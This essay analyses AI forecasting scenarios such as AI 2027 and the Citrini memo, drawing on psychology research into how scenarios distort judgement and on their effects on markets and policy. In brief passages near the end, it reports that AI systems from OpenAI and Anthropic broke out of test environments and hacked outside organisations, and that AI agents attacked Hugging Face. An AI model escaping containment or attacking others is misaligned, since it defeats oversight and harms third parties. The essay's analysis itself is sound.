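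The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review that ends with about ten predictions for the following year, has found a similar pattern in its own misses. In 2018 it predicted that access to Asian chip firms would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China. It marked this as a miss in 2019, but by 2022 chips were central to American export controls. It has also picked the right trend but the wrong company, for example by predicting that Apple would lead in AI that runs on people's own devices.

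The predictions about companies and products were more accurate (75%, counting partial successes as half) than those about geopolitics (38%). The geopolitical figure comes from only four predictions, so it is weak evidence alone. But *AI 2027* has so far been weak on China too, and the claim that failed in "Situational Awareness" was central to its account of international rivalry. Measurements of AI progress don't help predict what the Chinese government will decide.

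### What a ruler would have predicted

Before crediting a scenario with foresight, a planner should check how well a much simpler method would have done. Time horizons allow such a comparison. Extending METR's long-run trend from Claude's 15 minutes in early 2025 would have given about one hour by May 2026, and extending its faster recent trend would have given about four hours. The best published figure was just over three hours. The comparison is approximate because METR revised its tests in between, but extending the faster trend would have done about as well as *AI 2027*.

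Choosing the faster trend was difficult. Todd, who founded the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, says it was unclear in early 2025 whether the acceleration would last, and that he often forecast a rate halfway between the two. That was too slow, and so were most other people's forecasts. Todd expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve an unsolved problem of the kind that carries a Millennium Prize was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years.

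*AI 2027* did well compared with these forecasts. Todd counts it among the most accurate, and its revenue forecast was too low. It predicted $38 billion for the largest company in September 2026, against about $65 billion for Anthropic. However, if a dozen groups make forecasts that range from slow to fast, and progress turns out to be fast, one of the more aggressive groups will look best whether or not it had better reasons. Many of the predictions that came true followed from a single large bet by Kokotajlo's team on fast progress, so twenty successes provide much less than twenty times the evidence of one.

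These trends also may not measure the right thing. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compared them with new data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI at work. AI succeeded 80% of the time on tasks that took people about nine minutes at Google and, after an adjustment for faulty or ambiguous requests, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Naam calculates that the original *AI 2027* chart put this task length more than 100 times higher. Some of that gap was predictable, because METR times generally skilled programmers, and an expert who knows the field may be up to ten times faster. *AI 2027* had also warned that real work might differ from the benchmark. But allowing for experts' greater speed still leaves a tenfold gap, and Naam finds that the task length at OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trends implied.

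This doesn't necessarily contradict METR's finding at Anthropic, because researchers who give AI hundreds of short tasks could work much faster even if it can't reliably manage a long one. But it does mean that a scenario can match its chosen benchmark and still misdescribe the workplace the benchmark is supposed to represent.

Nobody could have predicted from trend lines alone that a company would build a powerful hacking system and withhold it from the public, or that the Pentagon would fall out with an AI developer over safety. If scenarios offer something that trend lines don't, it is predictions like these about how one development leads to another, but these are also the predictions with the loosest scoring.

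### Remembered successes

The State of AI Report is useful here because it grades every prediction it makes. Of 69 forecasts made from 2018 to 2025, it counts 33 hits, 13 partial successes and 23 misses, a hit rate of 48%. The most recent group did worst on full hits, with two out of ten. The grades are self-assigned, but the report publishes a reason for each one and leaves the original wording of the predictions unchanged.

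Even so, readers can't judge whether 48% is good or bad without knowing how hard the predictions were. The authors say they favour unusual events, such as the collapse of a particular acquisition. A result of 48% would be remarkable if each event had only a 20% chance of happening, but poor if each had a 60% chance. The forecasts don't include probabilities, so readers have to guess how likely each event was.

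Individual scenarios rarely have a full record like this. People remember *What 2026 Looks Like* because it looked right, and nobody has gone back to grade every AI scenario that bloggers, consultants and ministries wrote in 2021. Suppose 50 people had each written one, and each scenario had a 2% chance of looking right by luck. There would be about a 64% chance that at least one looked right, and people would now be discussing that one.

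*AI 2027* is better evidence in this respect. It was famous before anyone knew how it would turn out, and its authors had promised accuracy, so critics would have noticed a failure. It is also the same lead author's second scenario, which makes pure luck a less convincing explanation for the success of the first. Two scenarios are still a small sample, and Kokotajlo has said that the second covers something inherently harder to predict. The 2021 post mostly continued existing trends and worked out their effects on society. *AI 2027* does the same for about two years, but then AI takes over AI research in the scenario and the pace changes completely.

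A reader of Second Thoughts made the related criticism that *AI 2027* is two stories, and that the first proving accurate doesn't imply the second will. In the first, events continue roughly as normal until early 2027, and nearly all the grading so far concerns that part. Lifland expects some evidence about the second part to appear before it begins, and METR's estimate of AI's contribution to research is probably the best example to date. The scenario places the arrival of the superhuman coder in March 2027.

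## Do scenarios improve the judgement of the people who use them?

A scenario could improve or worsen its readers' judgement whether or not it predicts events correctly. Psychologists and management researchers have tested for both effects. The experiments below concern diplomacy, oil, mobile phones and freight rather than AI, but some participants were professional forecasters or senior planners.

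### The invasion of Poland

A detailed story cannot be more probable than any single event in it, because that event happens every time the whole story does. Rating the story as more likely than one of its events is a mistake psychologists call the conjunction fallacy.

In a study published in 1983, the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman tested this rule on 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the chance that the Russians would invade Poland and the superpowers would suspend relations. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together. In a second pair of questions, the mean was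 0.22% for a 30% fall in American oil consumption and 0.36% for the same fall combined with a dramatic rise in oil prices.

No forecaster contradicted themselves, since each saw only one version. The Polish scenario may also have given the second group a useful idea. A forecaster who had never thought of an invasion could reasonably raise their estimate after hearing of one. In that case, 0.14% was too low and the scenario helped. Relations continued through 1983, but that doesn't show which group's estimate was more accurate, because both groups thought a break very unlikely.

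That defence doesn't work when people see both versions side by side. Tversky and Kahneman asked 115 undergraduates whether a man picked at random from a health survey was more likely to have had a heart attack, or to have had a heart attack and be over 55. The second can't be more likely, yet 58% chose it. When the man over 55 was instead a different, unrelated person from the one who had had the heart attack, the error rate fell to 29%. The causal link between age and heart disease had evidently misled many of the students.

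Tversky and Kahneman suggest that when people estimate the chance of a cause and its effect both happening, they start from the chance of the effect given the cause, which is easier to judge, and then don't adjust enough. Suppose an invasion had a 1% chance and would lead to a break in relations 30% of the time. The chance of both would be 0.3%, but someone who starts from 30% and adjusts downwards may well end up with too high an estimate. This is a problem for grounded AI scenarios, because a well-sourced cause gives readers this kind of high starting point.

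A story also favours outcomes reached through a series of likely steps over outcomes that could happen in many individually unlikely ways. An author can narrate how a company automates its research, one success after another. The plan might instead fail because of a lawsuit, a power shortage or a problem nobody has thought of. None of these makes much of a story on its own, even if it is quite probable that at least one of them will happen.

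The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer disputes how deep-seated such errors are. *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*, by Collins, explains Gigerenzer's argument that many of them disappear when a question uses frequencies instead of probabilities. Rewording a question this way doesn't always remove the error. When Tversky and Kahneman asked 147 other students what percentage of the men surveyed fell into each group, 65% still gave the higher figure to the men who were over 55 and had had a heart attack. Frequencies are also hard to apply to the first superintelligence, since there are no earlier cases to count.

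Tversky and Kahneman thought scenarios could be useful for stimulating the imagination and showing that an outcome was feasible, but could be highly misleading as the main way to set probabilities.

### A total of 158%

The psychologist Philip Tetlock tested scenario exercises more directly and reported the results in his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014) says the project behind the book collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts. In the scenario exercises, experts imagined many possible futures for the Japanese economy and for Canada, which faced a possible breakup. According to the economist Bryan Caplan in *Mind Wide Open*, the experts' probabilities added up to about 100% before the exercise, as they should. Afterwards, the average expert's probabilities for Canada's futures added up to 158%.

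Tetlock's explanation is that scenarios turn a vague possibility such as "Canada breaks up" into several specific ones: Quebec secedes, the Maritime provinces stay with Ontario, Alberta considers joining the United States. Each is vivid and plausible, and an expert picturing one finds it hard to keep the alternatives in mind. Experts therefore raise the probability they give each outcome without lowering the others.

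The experts also became less accurate, because they had raised their probabilities for events that never happened. That finding depends partly on luck, since some of the same inflated probabilities would have looked accurate if Quebec had seceded. The total of 158% would have been a mistake either way.

In the scenario exercises, the largest errors came from open-minded specialists in the country concerned, the people a ministry would probably invite. Tetlock divided his experts into "hedgehogs", who interpret events through one big theory, and "foxes", who draw on many ideas. Foxes usually forecast better, partly because they change their minds more readily. According to Collins, in *Expert Political Judgment*, foxes surprised by events moved their probabilities about 59% as far as probability theory required, against 19% for hedgehogs. In the scenario exercises, this openness made foxes'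 judgements worse, while hedgehogs avoided the error because they dismissed the odder stories.

If an expert's probabilities add up to more than 100%, an analyst can scale them down afterwards. For example, if the expert gives four outcomes 60%, 40%, 35% and 23%, dividing each by 1.58 gives roughly 38%, 25%, 22% and 15%. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (2018) describes a more refined version of this correction, called coherentization, and reports that it can improve accuracy. But simple scaling doesn't change the ranking, so if the exercise raised the probability of the most vivid story the most, that probability will still be too high.

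An official could easily repeat the Canadian error with the five British AI scenarios, which come without probabilities. If the official reads them one at a time, guesses how likely each is, and never writes the five numbers side by side, the guesses may well add up to far more than 100%.

### Two stories about a phone

Planners often pair an optimistic scenario with a pessimistic one, hoping the two will balance. Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal (2019), in *When providing best-case and worst-case scenarios can be detrimental*, tested this on 68 business students in a forecasting course. The students saw charts of 20 weeks of demand for six phones and tablets, then forecast the next week's demand and decided how many units to produce.

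One group saw only the charts. The other two also read a best-case and a worst-case scenario for each product, worded mildly for one group and strongly for the other. For one phone, the best-case scenario praised its design and pricing, and the worst-case scenario described a dispute with the supplier of a key part.

| Group | Students | Mean forecast error (units) | Expected sales (units) |
|---|---|---|---|
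| No scenarios | 23 | 16.9 | 665 |
| Mild scenarios | 23 | 24.3 | 628 |
| Strong scenarios | 22 | 23.4 | 643 |

The researchers had generated the demand figures at random around an average of 125 units, so the best forecast for every product was 125. All three groups did worse than standard forecasting software, which had a mean error of 10.7. The two groups with scenarios did significantly worse than the group without.

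People who forecast from a chart tend to give too much weight to the latest point. On the steadier products, students without scenarios raised their forecast by about 1.1 units for every unit the latest week was above average, while students with scenarios raised it by about 1.5. Goodwin and colleagues infer that students believed the optimistic story after a recent rise and the pessimistic one after a recent fall, and discounted the other. An official who reads Slow Burn and Take-Off in the week that a new AI model breaks a record could make the same mistake, because only one of them would match the news.

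The scenarios didn't make students less overconfident either. The researchers asked how likely demand was to fall within 5% of each forecast, and used the answers to work out how much each student thought demand varied. Of the 408 estimates, 402 were too low, and the three groups did not differ significantly. Yet students who had received scenarios rated them as useful for forecasting, at more than 4 on a scale of 1 to 5, so their ratings did not show whether the scenarios had helped.

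This was a hard test for scenarios, though, because the stories contained no useful information. A real dispute with a supplier would affect sales, but these students could only do worse by taking the one in their story into account. The experiment shows that people overreact to irrelevant stories, even when the stories come in opposing pairs, but not that a scenario with true and relevant information would harm their judgement in the same way.

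### Wider ranges

Schoemaker (1993), in *Multiple scenario development*, argued that planners could use the conjunction fallacy to offset overconfidence. Most people give ranges that are too narrow when they estimate an uncertain quantity. Suppose a manager is 90% sure that next year's market share will be between 10% and 12%. After reading stories in which a rival collapses or halves its prices, the manager might widen the range to between 7% and 16%, because the stories make extreme results seem more likely than they are.

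Schoemaker's MBA students widened their ranges. But Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues point out in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (2014) that he had no control group, so the students might have widened them on a second attempt anyway. Kuhn and Sniezek (1996) used a control group and found the opposite. Their psychology students made forecasts, such as the murder rate in Chicago five decades ahead, and those who read one or more scenarios became more confident than those who read none. Phadnis and colleagues think the students' familiarity with the subject might also explain the difference between the two results, since Schoemaker let his students choose the issues.

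A third experiment, from 1987, supports the less favourable result. Goodwin and colleagues report that when Schnaars and Topol gave people optimistic, pessimistic and intermediate scenarios alongside past data, people became more confident but their forecasts were no more accurate. Even if Schoemaker was right about his students, widening ranges with scenarios helps only people whose ranges are too narrow. An analyst whose range was already about right would end up with one that is too wide.

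### Freight experts change their minds

Phadnis and colleagues ran their own tests with working experts in day-long workshops at a state transport department, an American seaport and a federal agency, all of which wanted advice on infrastructure for the next 30 years. The participants included owners of freight companies and government planners, and they knew the agencies would consider their views.

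At the first two workshops, the experts recommended for or against each investment and stated their confidence before discussing the scenarios. The researchers randomly assigned each expert to one of several scenarios, balancing the groups by type of employer. In the morning, each group discussed its scenario and voted on which investments would be useful or wasteful in it. In the afternoon, everyone saw the other scenarios and heard how the investments had fared in them.

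By the end of the morning at the seaport, the experts had changed 71% of their judgements, either in the recommendation or in their confidence. Of all the changed judgements, 47% became more favourable to the investment and 53% became less favourable. When the investment was useful in the experts' scenario, 63% of the changes were more favourable, and when it was wasteful, 69% were less favourable.

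Some of these changes may have been improvements, since an expert might learn from a scenario that a new rail line would be useless if trade moved elsewhere. But the scenarios were assigned at random, so two equally well-informed people could have given the port different advice about the same rail line because they read different scenarios. The evidence is also weakened because the groups' own votes determined which investments counted as useful. A group that had come to favour a project for some unrelated reason would produce the same pattern.

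The experts' average confidence barely changed, from 0.811 at the start to 0.814 after they had seen all the scenarios. Individuals changed their minds a great deal, but the increases and decreases in confidence cancelled out. This result matches neither Schoemaker's nor Kuhn and Sniezek's.

The most encouraging finding came from the federal workshop, where 27 experts chose how to invest in 13 kinds of infrastructure. Their options ranged from specific projects to a sum of money that the agency could allocate later. They chose the least flexible option 65% of the time before the workshop and 50% of the time after seeing several scenarios. The share choosing one of the two most flexible options rose from 20% to 34%. However, none of the three workshops had a control group that skipped the scenarios, and experts who had just spent a day on uncertainty may have guessed that flexibility was the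 right answer. No one yet knows whether the flexible choices were better.

### Forty-five minutes of training

The clearest evidence in favour of scenario methods comes from a forecasting tournament that an American intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011. One competing team, the Good Judgment Project, randomly assigned its forecasters to scenario training, probability training or no training. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) compared the accuracy of 1,593 forecasters in the first year.

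Each course took about 45 minutes. Scenario training taught people to imagine more futures and to use decision trees, which lay out how one event could lead to others. Probability training taught them to start from how often similar events had happened and to average several estimates. The forecasters then answered questions such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012.

Scenario training improved accuracy, and probability training improved it more. The table gives average Brier scores for questions that stayed open for at least a month. The tournament added the squared errors for all the possible answers, so a perfect forecaster would score 0, and one who always said 50% on yes-or-no questions would score 0.5.

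| Training | Alone, first week | Alone, last week | In a team, first week | In a team, last week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.22 |
| Scenario | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Probability | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.19 |

The gains from scenario training were modest, and in the last week the scenario-trained teams scored slightly worse than the untrained ones. By then, working in a team made more difference than either training course.

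The tournament and Tetlock's Canadian exercise tested different things, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. The tournament's scenario course warned people against overpredicting change and against giving mutually exclusive outcomes probabilities that add up to more than 100%, both errors the Canadian experts made. Imagining many futures may improve forecasts when people get these warnings and worsen them otherwise. The experiment can't confirm this, because nobody was taught to imagine futures without also getting the warnings. The tournament's questions also covered much shorter periods than most AI scenarios, staying open for 102 days on average, and forecasters could learn from their scores.

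### From students to officials

Expertise did little to prevent errors in these studies. The Istanbul forecasters made the same kind of error as students, and the Canadian exercise distorted specialists' judgement most. Officials also overrate claims presented without a story. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) surveyed 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than 40 NATO allies and partners. He asked some of them for the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and others for the chance of the reverse. Across 280 questions of this kind, the average answers to the two versions added up to 110%, when they should have totalled no more than 100%. Officials might overrate a vivid account of an AI attack even more than these plain, one-sentence claims.

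The officials were about as overconfident as members of the public who took the same survey. When they gave a statement a 90% chance, it was true less than 60% of the time. Spending two minutes reading about earlier officials' overconfidence cut their average penalty from 0.291 to 0.274, which was still worse than the 0.250 they would have scored by answering 50% to everything. A government could easily put a similar warning at the front of a scenario, but Friedman didn't test that.

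Official advice differs from quick survey answers, however. Friedman cites a study of 1,514 forecasts that Canadian intelligence analysts made in their jobs, which found that the analysts were underconfident. Professional caution and review by colleagues may correct a first impression, or overcorrect it. A minister who reads a scenario quickly probably judges it more as the survey respondents did, and a team that spends three months on one more as the analysts did.

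The students' forecasts of phone sales are a weaker guide to AI than the officials' answers. Goodwin's students had 20 weeks of data with no trend, while AI has strong trends and few comparable precedents. An official can also learn something true and important from a good AI scenario, for example that a company might keep its best model for internal use. Ignoring such a scenario could be worse than overreacting to it. But the students could have learned from their errors a week later, whereas an official who misjudges the chance of superintelligence may wait years to find out.

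Grounding a scenario in current research could increase its influence on people's judgement, for better or worse. In the seaport workshop, experts changed only 37% of the judgements they had been certain of, about half the overall rate. Phadnis and colleagues suggest that a scenario may need detailed and cogent arguments to influence senior people who know their industry. Careful sourcing could therefore help convince a sceptical minister of a real danger, but also of a well-documented story that is wrong.

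### Several scenarios and one decision

Giving people more than one scenario doesn't by itself protect them from poor judgement. The students discounted whichever of their two stories didn't fit, and the experts on Canada gave some credence to every scenario. The federal freight workshop went better, perhaps because the experts judged the same investments in every scenario and each group had to explain its verdict to the others. People find it harder to ignore an inconvenient scenario when they hear about it from someone who has worked through it. Goodwin and colleagues similarly propose having separate groups work from the optimistic and pessimistic stories before anyone decides. They also note evidence that people become less overconfident when they write the scenarios themselves.

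The output users must produce from scenarios matters at least as much as the number of scenarios they read. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Scenario Planning Influences Strategic Decisions* describes a credit union whose only corporate sponsor was the energy company Enron. Its managers considered scenarios in which they could not rely on Enron for growth, and reduced their dependence on it. The credit union survived Enron's collapse in 2001. The managers could see that they were exposed without knowing how likely a collapse was. However, this is a single remembered success, and other firms may have spent money reducing their dependence on sponsors that never failed.

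Asking people for a decision instead of a probability does not help if the decision depends on a number. Goodwin's students made worse production choices as well as worse forecasts. When the researchers replaced the students' forecasts with the software's and adjusted every production plan to use the factory's full capacity, the groups no longer differed significantly. The groups had not differed significantly in how often they left capacity unused, so the worse forecasts probably caused the worse choices. A finance ministry that used Transformation Economy to set the size of an unemployment reserve would face the same problem, because overestimating the risk would lead it to budget too much. Using the scenario to check whether the benefits office could process twice as many claims would be much safer.

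Tetlock still sees a use for scenarios. Axios' *A new science of prediction* (2020) quotes an essay in which he and J. Peter Scoblic argue that scenarios are often too broad and forecasts too narrow. A ministry that wants to use both could ask its staff for probabilities before they read any scenario and again afterwards, and require each set to add up to 100%. Anyone who raised the probability of Take-Off would have to lower another, and the ministry could ask what evidence justified the change.

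## Can a published scenario change the future it describes?

An official who comes to think Take-Off is more likely may act on that belief, perhaps by funding safety research or by urging faster AI development. If enough people do so, they change how likely Take-Off is. Researchers call it reflexivity when a public account of the future changes what people do, and so changes the future. Unlike people reading a storm forecast, the readers of an AI scenario may be able to affect the outcome, since they may include those who build, fund and regulate AI. This makes it hard to separate a scenario's accuracy from its influence.

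Sarma and colleagues note that optimistic forecasts of AI progress may speed it up by attracting money and researchers, while pessimistic ones may slow it down by discouraging investment or making people complacent.

### Warnings that worked and warnings that were wrong

A scenario is self-fulfilling if people's reactions make it more likely to come true. For example, a rumour that a bank is about to fail can ruin a sound bank if depositors rush to withdraw their money. A scenario is self-defeating if the reactions make it less likely, as when people heed a warning.

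A warning that prevented a disaster can look the same afterwards as one that was wrong. Suppose a health ministry publishes a scenario in which hackers use AI to shut down its hospitals, then spends a year improving security, and no attack succeeds. The scenario's author thinks the chance of a successful attack was 60% without the new security and 10% with it. A critic thinks it was 10% either way. Both views implied a 90% chance that no attack would succeed after the improvements, so the outcome doesn't favor either one.

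Other evidence could settle the argument. Security logs might show that attackers had tried to exploit the flaws the ministry fixed, or hackers might have shut down similar hospitals in countries that did nothing. But a worldwide event such as the arrival of superintelligence has no comparison group.

Kokotajlo and colleagues, who wrote *AI 2027*, will win $100 from a sceptic if AI reaches their superhuman coder milestone by the end of 2028. They now recommend that governments slow AI down, which would make them more likely to lose the bet. Authors can make it easier to tell a wrong forecast from an averted one by saying what would happen if nobody intervened. The AI Futures Project does this for *AI 2040*, saying that superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 without decisive action by the American and Chinese governments.

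### How Moore's law became a plan

Moore's law is the observation that the number of components on a computer chip doubles about every two years. Sarma and colleagues use it as their example of a projection that helped make itself true. It began as a description of a trend, but the American semiconductor industry's association then used it as the baseline for its technology roadmaps, and companies, investors and governments planned their research around it. Gordon Moore himself called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because every company knew it would fall behind if it didn't keep to the curve.

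The roadmaps helped because chipmaking depends on many companies being ready at once. A firm that builds chipmaking machines must start work years before its customers need them. If it expects the rest of the industry to be ready for the next generation of chips on a certain date, it has good reason to aim for the same date.

The engineers still had to be able to do the work. If the association had announced that chips would improve a hundredfold every year, companies would have missed the target however many people believed in it. Nobody knows how fast chips would have improved without the roadmaps, so the accuracy of Moore's law reflects both foresight and effort. Unlike the roadmaps, *AI 2027* doesn't set targets or deadlines for suppliers, and its authors don't want the story to come true.

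### Who read *AI 2027*?

Within a few weeks of publication, *AI 2027* had drawn almost a million visitors to its website, by Kokotajlo and colleagues' count, and team members had given talks at Harvard, the Federation of American Scientists and OpenAI.

Its best-known reader in government is the US vice president, JD Vance. Axios' *First look* (2026) states as fact that he read it. The evidence is a May 2025 interview with the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI #117*, in which Vance said he had read "the paper of the guy that you had on". He didn't name the paper or the guy, but Douthat had just questioned Kokotajlo about his forecast for 2027 in *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (2025), so it seems safe to assume Vance meant this scenario.

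The interview gives little sign that *AI 2027* changed Vance's mind. He expected AI to affect the economy relatively slowly, and thought truck drivers might end up with better hours and higher wages. He worried about what AI could do to cybersecurity and communications. When Douthat asked whether the United States could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause as well.

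Readers of the interview drew opposite conclusions from that answer. One critic thought it showed that *AI 2027* had completely failed to make officials take a pause seriously. Others, including Mowshowitz, were encouraged that Vance hadn't dismissed the idea. But an American politician worried about China could easily have given the same answer without reading the scenario.

Public evidence shows that *AI 2027* had prominent readers and that its authors gained access to lawmakers, but it doesn't link any government decision to the scenario. In September 2026, Kokotajlo, one of the scenario's authors, told a Senate subcommittee that AI companies should be far more transparent and spend much less of their computing power on AI research, as he recounts in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*. The senators may have wanted to hear from him because of *AI 2027*, but his past work at OpenAI and a recent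 attack by AI agents on the company Hugging Face could also explain their interest.

In August 2026, Kokotajlo said on the podcast of Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, that *AI 2027* "helped advance" the public debate. That is plausible, but it is his own assessment. He was also encouraged that, after *AI 2040* came out, about 1,000 employees of AI companies signed a petition saying governments should be able to slow AI development. The timing doesn't show that the scenario caused the petition. In July 2026, AI systems from OpenAI and Anthropic also broke out of their test environments and hacked outside organisations, which gave people in the industry another reason to worry.

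The influence of *AI 2027* on other scenario writers is better documented than its influence on policy decisions, because the Centre for Future Generations cited it as a source. Similar evidence for a policy decision might be a memo that cites the scenario, or drafts of a plan from before and after officials read it.

### A memo from 2028 and a bad Monday

A scenario's effect on share prices should be easier to detect, since investors can react within hours. On Sunday 22 February 2026, the investment research firm Citrini Research published "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", a fictional memo from June 2028 written with the investment manager Alap Shah. *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026) summarises the plot. Companies replace office workers with AI and spend the savings on more AI, which lets them lay off more people. The laid-off workers spend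 less and default on their mortgages. Unemployment reaches 10.2%, and the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, falls by 38%.

On the Monday, the Dow Jones index fell by more than 800 points, or 1.66%, and software shares were hit especially hard, according to Fortune (2026). The market commentator James DePorre (2026) called the memo the primary reason for the selling, but also said investors were already nervous about AI. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested more cautiously that this might be the first market dip "partly caused" by self-published fiction. FXStreet's *The Citrini report* (2026) asked whether the fall was really about AI.

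The best evidence that the memo mattered is that shares in the companies it mentioned all fell by several percent, more than the Dow did, according to Oninvest. But investors were selling software shares generally, and the memo was largely about software. A better test would compare these companies with similar ones that the memo left out. Without that comparison, "partly caused" is a fair description, but how much the memo contributed is unknown.

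Citrini and Shah had called the memo a thought experiment rather than a forecast. In *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, the economist Paul Krugman compared the reaction to the memo with the reaction to the 1938 radio drama *The War of the Worlds*, which some listeners mistook for news of a Martian invasion. Investors who knew the memo was hypothetical could still have sold, either because they noticed a risk they had overlooked or because they expected everyone else to sell.

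A fall in prices could make parts of the memo's story more likely and other parts less likely. If lenders became afraid of software companies and charged them more, the companies would be more likely to default, as they do in the memo. If investors became warier of AI, companies would have less money to spend on it, and the layoffs might come more slowly.

Four days after the memo appeared, the payments company Block announced that it was cutting 40% of its workforce, and its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said AI tools had changed how to run a company. Block almost certainly began planning such a large cut before the memo came out, even though the announcement seemed to bear out the memo's scenario. Its shares rose by nearly 14% the next day, which may encourage other executives to make similar cuts more than any memo could.

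### What economists answered

Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, published the most detailed reply that Lichtenberg describes. Its author, Frank Flight, noted that job advertisements for software engineers had risen by 11% in a year and that daily use of generative AI at work was stable. He also argued that rapid automation would limit itself, because replacing office workers very quickly would require so much computing power that its price would rise until some workers were cheaper than the machines.

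Flight's main objection was that total demand would collapse as it does in the memo only if wages collapsed and company owners left almost all their gains unspent. When AI lets a company produce more at lower cost, either prices fall, which leaves customers with more money, or profits rise, and the owners spend, invest or pay tax on them. Other economists argued from history that productivity booms fuel growth, as Cingari (2026) sums up their message in *Economists Challenge Citrini's AI Doom Thesis, Call It 'Allegorical'*.

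The job figures are good evidence against any claim that software work was already collapsing, but they are weak evidence about 2028. The memo has some historical support. During the "Engels' pause" in early industrial Britain, output per person grew while wages stagnated. Robert Allen, the economist who named it, thinks the United States and Britain have been in another since the early 1970s. That history makes it credible that workers could gain little from AI for a long time. It doesn't support the financial crash in the memo, because output kept growing during the pause.

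### Does a story about a race encourage one?

Critics of *AI 2027* worry that a vivid story about a race with China could help cause that race. Suppose American officials would slow AI development if they saw at least a 60% chance that China would do the same, and they currently put the chance at 65%. They then read a story in which China steals an American model and races ahead with it. Their estimate drops to 55%, so they speed up. China sees this and speeds up too, and the officials conclude that the story was right about China. The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China #3* similarly tells people who say America will never be able to make a deal with China that their attitude would prevent one.

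One critic added that *AI 2027* is too comfortable for American readers because Chinese AI is never safe in the story and American AI sometimes is, so caring about safety and wanting America to win lead to the same policy. In a post discussed in Reboot's *The Future is Constructed, Not Predicted*, Saffron Huang called the attempt at accurate prediction itself highly counterproductive for good outcomes. She argued that forecasting credentials and a very specific story give a false impression to people who haven't thought much about AI.

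In a footnote, Kokotajlo and Lifland deny that they are trying to create a self-fulfilling prophecy and say they hope that what they depict will not happen. The team also planned to award prizes for the best alternative scenarios. On Lawfare's podcast, Kokotajlo argued for publishing on the grounds that superintelligence would change a great deal very quickly and that too few people are thinking about it. If he is right, staying silent would leave governments and the public to improvise.

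Readers can take a warning as a call to arms even if it wasn't meant as one. The argument that silence wouldn't stop the race is stronger, because AI companies openly say they are trying to build superintelligence, and they would continue if nobody wrote scenarios. *AI 2027* also can't have started the US rivalry with China. The United States had restricted chip exports since 2022, and "Situational Awareness" had urged it to protect its lead ten months before *AI 2027* appeared. The scenario could still have strengthened the rivalry, or weakened it, since in one of its two endings the race destroys humanity. Neither effect has been shown, but researchers could look for one by asking officials, before and after they read the scenario, how likely China is to honour a deal.

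*AI 2040*, by the same authors, is openly intended to influence events. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), describes the plan as a minimum standard that voters can use to judge whether a politician's proposal leads to an outcome as good. According to the Croatian news site tportal, Kokotajlo expects that a US president will one day panic about AI, and hopes that ideas like the plan will be part of public debate by then.

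A recommended future can mislead its readers too. In *AI 2040*, the United States does little to regulate AI at home until it has a deal with China. Kokotajlo told Lawfare in August that he might regret this choice, because he thinks a deal is more likely if America has already started to regulate its own companies. An official who followed the story closely could wait for a deal when it would be better to regulate at home first.

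### Who gains from being believed?

Some scenario authors can profit if readers believe them. Soon after Aschenbrenner published "Situational Awareness", Lawfare reported that he was raising millions of dollars for an investment fund based on its thesis. Citrini sells investment research, and Shah manages investments. None of this shows that they wrote anything they didn't believe, or that anyone traded improperly on the memo. Citadel Securities, which wrote the rebuttal, also makes money from markets.

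Authors without investments also have interests. Kokotajlo left OpenAI partly to speak more freely and now runs a non-profit, which still needs attention and donors. A defence ministry that publishes stories about future threats may be asking for money to meet them. Sarma and colleagues disclose that RAND paid for their review from its own income and philanthropic gifts, and state that donors had no influence on the findings. They also disclose that AI models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic wrote most of the first draft, which the researchers checked and revised.

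Interests can also affect the data that scenario authors rely on. OpenAI funded FrontierMath's development and had access to most of its problems and solutions. According to Sarma and colleagues, the mathematicians who contributed problems didn't know this, and it became public only on the day OpenAI announced a new model's results. A scenario author could have cited those results accurately without knowing that OpenAI had funded the test.

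A financial interest doesn't make a claim false. Aschenbrenner predicted that investment in AI would soar, and it did. But Sarma and colleagues warn that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, so they can all make the same mistake. A minister who wants a second opinion should therefore check that it comes from people with different funders and social circles.

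## Can a scenario tell planners how likely a risk is?

Even an adviser with no stake in AI can't use a scenario alone to tell a minister how likely a harm is. The scenario describes one way the harm could happen, but the minister needs to know the chance of it happening in any way.

Suppose an energy ministry is worried about a national blackout lasting more than three days. Its staff write a scenario in which criminals use AI to cause one within two years. In the scenario, an AI system becomes able to find unknown flaws in the software that runs the grid, someone steals a copy, a gang buys it, the gang uses it to attack the grid, the attack gets past the defences, and the failure spreads nationwide. If each of these six steps has an 80% chance given the ones before it, the chance of all six is about 26%. For the blackout to last more than three days, the backup controls and the first attempt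 at a restart must also fail. If each of those failures has a 70% chance, the chance of the whole scenario is about 13%.

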